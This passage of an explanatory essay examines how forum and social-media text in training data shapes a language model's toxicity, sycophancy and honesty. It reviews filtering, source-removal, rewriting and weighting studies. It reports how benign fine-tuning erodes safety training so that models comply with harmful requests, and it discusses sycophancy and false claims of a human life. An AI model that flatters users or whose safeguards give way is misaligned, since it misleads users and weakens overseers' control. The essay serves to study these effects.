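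The counts are rough. When native speakers checked samples from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the software had identified. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the documents were song lyrics, many of which the banned-word filter would probably remove.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on equal numbers of web documents in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents in African American English. Those documents were about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the filters gave transcripts of natural speech in the dialect higher scores than tweets and lyrics, so filters may remove more of the dialect speakers' writing when it comes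 from a social platform.

*Toxicity of the Commons* cites research showing that attempts to block pornography also remove text connected with LGBTQ+ people. The 2023 survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* cites two studies in which removing toxic text also marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities.

Removing this text could make a model worse at understanding some of its users. It might mistake a friendly remark in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult. Deas and colleagues did not train models to measure such effects. They note that African American users in one study preferred chatbots to write in mainstream English, so the main reason to keep the text is to help models understand the dialect rather than write in it. Adding more online text in the dialect wouldn't necessarily help, because native speakers judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts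 left in C4 reinforce stereotypes.

### The case for filtering

Filtering is most attractive when a developer can't rely on later safeguards. Without steering or tuning to correct it, Li and colleagues' model became more toxic when its training text included 4chan posts, and people who download an open model can use it without those corrections. Even a little harmful text can matter in later training. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that adding a small proportion of unsafe examples to Llama 3.1 8B's training data raised its rate of unsafe replies from 32.0% to 40.7% on one test and from 62% to 86% on another.

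Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data also makes it hard for someone else to teach the model that subject later. *Deep Ignorance* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained without text about biological threats. Their knowledge of the subject stayed low even after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. But a safeguard added after pretraining quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

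*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that filtering can have lasting effects, but it concerns specialised knowledge. Insults require very little knowledge, and a model can learn the words from novels or news reports. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), classifiers flagged 3.1% of sentences as toxic in a collection that included children's books, subtitles and speech to children. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage. A hostile thread similarly gives a model examples of hostility, so filtering may do little to stop the model from matching the thread's tone.

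### The case for keeping some of it

An assistant will meet hostile people whatever its developer removes from the training text, and it has to recognise what they are doing. The results on recognition from Longpre and colleagues support keeping some toxic text for this reason, as does a more recent experiment on harmful requests.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. All the models then had instruction tuning that included examples of refusing harmful requests, after which they almost never complied with such requests. The researchers next fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but can weaken earlier safety training. This is how often the models then complied:

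| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing everything except the safest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The loss of varied text could also explain the result, and the five-point gap is small enough that the experiment needs repeating. The larger improvements came from adding text that dealt with harmful subjects responsibly. Because the researchers added each kind of text on top of the previous ones, the table doesn't show how well the refusals or the essays would have worked alone.

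This experiment shows that a filtered model can look safe immediately after post-training and still lose that safety easily. A developer who tests a filter only on the finished assistant could miss this weakness. The experiment measured compliance with dangerous requests, so it isn't direct evidence about insults or agreement with them.

Developers can also keep harmful text and change how a model learns from it. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model later wrote an answer, the software discarded continuations likely to lead to the marker. Together with the added text, this reduced the success rate to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the marker was introduced only during instruction tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly reports benefits from starting early, either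 at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a more selective method. It estimates which tokens in the training text contribute most to toxic output, then suppresses their influence during training while keeping the rest of the document. The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones. A small model can make the estimates for a larger one, which reduces the computation needed. For forum text, this could preserve a useful answer that contains an insult, whereas an ordinary filter must keep or discard the whole comment.

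## What changing the share or the form of forum text does

Developers can filter out some of a forum's text, leave out the whole forum, give it more weight, or present its posts in a different form. Any of these choices could affect a model's character, but most experiments on them have measured only how well the models answer exam-style questions.

### Removing a whole source

As well as testing filters, Longpre and colleagues tested what happens when a source is missing. They used the Pile, a large open collection of training text, and sorted its 22 sources into nine groups. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on everything and nine more with one group left out of each. The table shows the percentage changes for five of those models, compared with the model trained on everything:

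| Group removed | Share of training text | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Social" | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Pages that Reddit users linked to | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Other web pages | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |

Removing the "Social" group made almost no difference on average, but the group contains nothing from Reddit or Twitter. Its only source that clearly counts as social platform text is the technology forum Hacker News. The rest consists of chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, proceedings of the European Parliament, emails from the energy company Enron, and subtitles from films and YouTube.

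The average for toxic output also combines two changes in opposite directions. Longpre and colleagues had each model continue every prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. Without the "Social" group, that share fell from 88.9% to 85.4% for toxic prompts and rose from 45.4% to 47.2% for harmless ones. Either change could be due to chance, because each model was trained only once.

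The test provides little evidence about models trained with a heavy weight on conversation, such as PaLM. In the earlier invented example, 10% of platform replies and 1% of other text were hostile. Removing a platform with a weight of 1.2% would lower the hostile share of all training text from 1.11% to 1%. Removing one with a weight of 50% would lower it from 5.5% to 1%.

Removing the pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted reduced toxic output much more than removing the "Social" group did. Those pages made up a larger share of the text, so the comparison is uneven. But the result suggests that a platform can influence a model's tone through the pages its users recommend, even if the model never trains on their comments.

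The effect on question answering varied by subject. Without the "Social" group, scores fell by 3.5% on common-sense questions and rose by 3.5% on academic ones. Removing Wikipedia lowered the common-sense score by even more (4.4%), so the drop without "Social" is weak evidence that conversation teaches common sense.

### Dolma with and without Reddit

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison for Reddit in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 versions of open training collections, including a later release of Dolma with and without its Reddit text. For each version they used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to about a billion parameters, and three random starting points, for a total of 1,050 models. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest models.

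The researchers tested whether small experiments can predict which training text will work best for a larger model. They report how often these predictions were right but give no separate result for removing Reddit. The Allen Institute for AI, which led the project, has published a table of results by model size, training text, benchmark, training step and starting point. Anyone can use it to calculate how removing Reddit changed scores on each of ten benchmarks at each model size.

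A small difference in that table would be hard to interpret. At the largest size, scores on most benchmarks varied between otherwise identical runs by a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some of the training texts. With three runs on each side, the standard error of the difference would then be

√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points,

so a gap of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance. The smaller models offer less help than their number suggests, because the researchers stopped the second and third runs early at those sizes.

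All ten benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge or reasoning. One, Social IQa, has questions about social situations, such as how someone would feel after a friend's remark. It would be interesting to know whether Reddit data helps with these questions, but that wouldn't show how the model talks to people, because a model can understand why a remark hurts and still make such remarks.

The models are more useful for studying character than their benchmark scores. The Allen Institute for AI has released them at every size, so researchers could test for hostility, sycophancy, honesty and calibration without paying for pretraining. For example, they could have both versions reply to small talk and to forum threads, then compare how often each insults someone or claims to have children. They could also give both versions the same post-training and repeat the tests.

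A finding by Magnusson and colleagues could make such tests more sensitive. The probability a small model gave to the correct answer was often a better guide to how larger models would rank than the number of questions it got right. On two programming benchmarks, switching to probabilities raised the share of correct predictions from about chance to 80%. A researcher could similarly measure the probabilities a model gives to a rude reply and a polite one, instead of waiting for it to write an insult.

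Two other versions of Dolma in the collection are also relevant. One lacks Flan, a set of instructions with answers, and could help show whether such data makes base models yield to users. The other lacks both computer code and Stack Exchange, so it would be less informative about forums, because any difference could come from the missing code.

If the models with and without Reddit had the same character, that would still be limited evidence that forum text doesn't affect character. Reddit supplied 2.9% of the tokens in the earlier release of Dolma, and at that rate the largest model would have trained on about 3 billion tokens of Reddit text. The version without Reddit may still contain discussion pages from other sites. Small models may also be less sensitive to their training text. When Longpre and colleagues varied the age of the pretraining text, each year of difference between that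 text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and only 0.08 in one with 20 million.

### How Dolma selected and assembled Reddit posts

The Reddit text in Dolma is also very different from what people see on the site. Soldaini and colleagues took posts from December 2005 to March 2023 and discarded comments shorter than 500 characters. They set a lower minimum of 400 characters for posts that start threads, because those looked better than comments when the researchers inspected them.

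Dolma's length rule alone removes most of Reddit's conversation, since most comments are no longer than two or three sentences. It filters out most one-line insults, jokes and expressions of agreement, while explanations and long stories remain.

For BlenderBot, Roller and colleagues did nearly the opposite, keeping comments as short as five characters and dropping those longer than 128 tokens, which is roughly 500 characters of English. Two models "trained on Reddit" can therefore have almost no training comments in common.

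Soldaini and colleagues also dropped comments with a score below three, reasoning that low-scoring comments are more likely to be deep in a thread or to provoke emotional arguments. This rule probably removes some abuse, but it also removes comments from people who disagreed with the local majority. Since scores partly reflect how well a comment fits the community's style, the remaining comments may be more conformist than the full discussion.

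The researchers excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that contained a lot of adult material. They also left out posts that moderators had removed or that their authors had deleted or marked as adult. They applied a toxicity filter and removed duplicates, including jokes that users paste into many threads.

Soldaini and colleagues then had to decide how to turn threads into documents. They compared three methods using models with 1.2 billion parameters:

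- Every post and comment is a separate document.
- Comments from the same thread form a dialogue, while the post that started the thread is a separate document.
- The post and all the comments below it form one document.

Keeping comments as separate documents gave the best results on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers suspect that the artificial formatting used to join comments made the other versions harder to learn from, but they did not investigate further.

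For character, the choice could matter more than it does for HellaSwag. A model trained on whole threads learns how people reply to particular remarks, whereas a model trained on separate comments sees the replies without the remarks. In Baheti and colleagues' sample, people agreed in 42% of their replies to offensive comments and 13% of their replies to inoffensive ones. If a tenth of comments are offensive, the overall rate of agreement is

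0.1 × 42% + 0.9 × 13% = 15.9%.

A model trained on threads can learn that people agree more often after an insult, and so learn to agree more with insults itself. If the comments are separated, the model can still learn the phrases people use to agree, but it has little chance to learn this pattern.

However, separating comments removes the surrounding remarks that can show that a comment is a joke or that other users thought it was wrong. Dolma's developers chose separate comments because of their benchmark results, so the effect on hostility, sycophancy and honesty is still unknown.

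### Rewriting posts as questions and answers

Developers can change the form of forum text more drastically by having a language model rewrite it. The mid-training data for OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, includes Reddit to Flashcards, a collection of questions and answers that a model generated from Reddit posts.

Suppose someone asks on a forum whether boiling tap water gets rid of lead, and a user replies, "lol no, it makes it worse. Found that out with my old house. Buy a proper filter." A rewritten version might keep the question and answer that boiling does not remove lead, that evaporation can increase its concentration, and that a filter certified for lead can help. This keeps the information but removes the mockery and the user's personal experience.

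Rewriting of this kind should make a model less likely to copy a forum's rudeness or claim that it owns a house. It offers much less protection against false beliefs. If the user had said that boiling removes lead, a rewriter that accepted this false claim would repeat it in polite, well-organised prose. The new version might be more harmful than the original because it would no longer look like a casual remark from a stranger.

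The effect on calibration depends on whether the rewriter keeps, removes or adds expressions of doubt. "I think it's lead, but get it tested" might become a definite statement in a flashcard, because study questions usually have definite answers. A careful rewriter could instead add doubt that the original user should have expressed. In either case, the model learns how confident the rewriter sounds as well as the forum's facts.

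Rewriting forum posts could also add sycophancy that the originals lacked. The chatbot doing the rewriting could carry its own reassuring, vague manner into the text, as may happen when chatbots write instruction data. The risk is higher when it turns personal problems into advice than when it makes flashcards about chemistry or history.

Changing the form may also change which part of a model's behaviour the text affects. Vetter and colleagues' documents affected assistants more after a language model turned them into new questions and answers, so rewritten forum text could influence an assistant more than raw threads do, whether the influence is good or bad. Maini and colleagues' rewritten web pages made models harder to misuse, so the content and purpose of the rewriting evidently matter.

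To separate the effects of tone and format, a researcher could train one model on the original posts, another on neutral rewrites, and a third on question-and-answer versions that keep the users' tone. If only the third became rude to people who asked ordinary questions, the likely cause would be the combination of tone and format.

### How developers choose the weights

After deciding on the form, a developer still has to choose how much of the training mixture a source should supply. Companies once set these shares mostly by judgement and a few trials. Automatic methods now search for the best shares, usually by training many small models on different mixtures and fitting a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the shares.

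*Organize the Web* (2025), which introduced a system called WebOrganizer, applies this approach to web pages. Its classifiers sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, including separate formats for comment sections and question-and-answer forums. The researchers then searched for the mixture that would give the best results on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The search therefore raised or lowered the weight of forum pages according to how much they helped on those tests, regardless of their tone.

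An invented example shows what such a search ignores. Suppose small models score 40, 42 and 41 on a benchmark when forum text makes up 0%, 10% and 20% of their training. A curve through these points is

score = 40 + 0.35w − 0.015w²,

where w is the forum share in per cent. The curve peaks at about 12%, so that is the share the method would choose. Now suppose that the rate of rude replies rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the same range. The method would still choose 12%, because rudeness isn't in the formula. If the developer subtracted two points for every percentage point of rudeness, the best share would fall to 5%.

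Developers could include character in this way, but they would have to measure each trait reliably in very small models. Magnusson and colleagues show that even ordinary benchmarks don't always allow this. Ranking the training texts by the performance of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted about 80% of comparisons between billion-parameter models. But the computation needed for a good prediction varied enormously between benchmarks, and Social IQa was hard to predict at every size. Rudeness after post-training might be even harder to predict.

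The choice of benchmark also affects the result. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, a developer who cared only about academic questions would have dropped the "Social" group, and one who cared only about common sense would have kept it. Optimised weights are therefore good evidence of what helps with particular tests, but not of how much conversation a model should train on to have a good character.

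### Picking posts as examples for an assistant

Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so developers can choose individual posts by hand. *LIMA* (2023) describes an assistant tuned on 1,000 examples, most of them from online communities. The researchers took 400 from Stack Exchange and 150 from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people write short stories in response to prompts.

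"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" selected Stack Exchange examples mostly with automatic rules, including a minimum score and limits on length. It selected Reddit examples by hand because witty or sarcastic comments there often received more votes than informative ones. It also took 70 questions from r/AskReddit but used them only to test the model, since the top answers were not necessarily reliable.

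One of the rules *LIMA* used to filter Stack Exchange removed answers written in the first person. This probably helped prevent the assistant from describing a human life of its own. It would also have removed many answers containing "I think", which people on the site often use to express doubt. The rule could therefore make the model sound more confident as well as helping it be honest about itself, although *LIMA* does not test for either effect.

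In a comparison of smaller models, tuning on filtered rather than unfiltered Stack Exchange answers raised the average helpfulness rating by about half a point on a six-point scale. ChatGPT gave the ratings.

*COIG-CQIA* (2024) compares a wider range of platforms, all Chinese. The researchers tuned separate models on material from sources such as the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu, and Ruozhiba, a joke forum whose name roughly means "the moron forum". Ruozhiba users post absurd questions that depend on wordplay or faulty logic, such as whether someone with broken Bluetooth earphones should see a dentist or an ear doctor.

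Surprisingly, Yi-34B, the larger model tested, scored highest overall when tuned on Ruozhiba. This led to headlines about a joke forum being the best source of Chinese training data, but the forum supplied only the questions. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and people checked the results, leaving 240 examples. The answers in the Zhihu and Xiaohongshu data came largely from users.

GPT-4 also scored the models, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. The comparison therefore can't show that Ruozhiba's users write better training text than Zhihu's. A fairer test would have the same model answer questions from every platform, then repeat the comparison with users' own replies.

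The questions may still have contributed, because many of them have a false premise that a good answer has to explain. Practice at this might make a model less likely to accept a user's mistaken framing, a form of sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured. If so, nonsensical forum questions could help make an assistant more honest, provided that someone other than the forum's users writes the answers.

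### The missing experiment

The most informative experiment would pretrain otherwise identical models on different shares of platform text, put them through full post-training, and test all four traits before and after it. Models trained on a large share of such text, such as PaLM, have existed for years. Longpre and colleagues also list conversation as half of the training text for LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model. Neither model has a published counterpart trained without this text.

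Tice and colleagues' experiment on writing about AI is a good template because it covered both pretraining and substantial post-training. Researchers could train several models at each of three shares of platform text, 0%, 5% and 50%. They would need to choose the replacement text as carefully as the posts, because if they used encyclopedia articles, the models would also differ in how much conversation of any kind they were trained on. Training another model on interviews, letters and film dialogue would help show whether platform conversation has a different effect from other conversation.

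The researchers would also need to compare whole threads with separate comments, keeping forum text at the same share of the training data. Otherwise, developers could wrongly conclude that raw threads are harmless because long, upvoted comments were, or could discard useful explanations because raw threads caused harm.

Most of the test prompts should look nothing like a forum, which makes some effects hard to detect. In the earlier mixture example, raising the platform share from 5% to 50% increased the rate of hostile replies to a formal request only from 1.0% to 1.4%. The researchers would need about 12,000 replies from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the classifier made mistakes. They would also need separate tests for giving way under pushback, false claims of having a human life, and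 confidence in wrong answers, since a model could improve on one while getting worse on another.

The experiment could begin with a small model. Comparing two mixtures at a billion parameters, DataDecide's largest size, would take six pretraining runs, three for each mixture. DataDecide completed 75 runs at that size. A clear effect would justify a larger test, but a null result would be less conclusive, because a small model may not be capable enough to keep up a consistent character.
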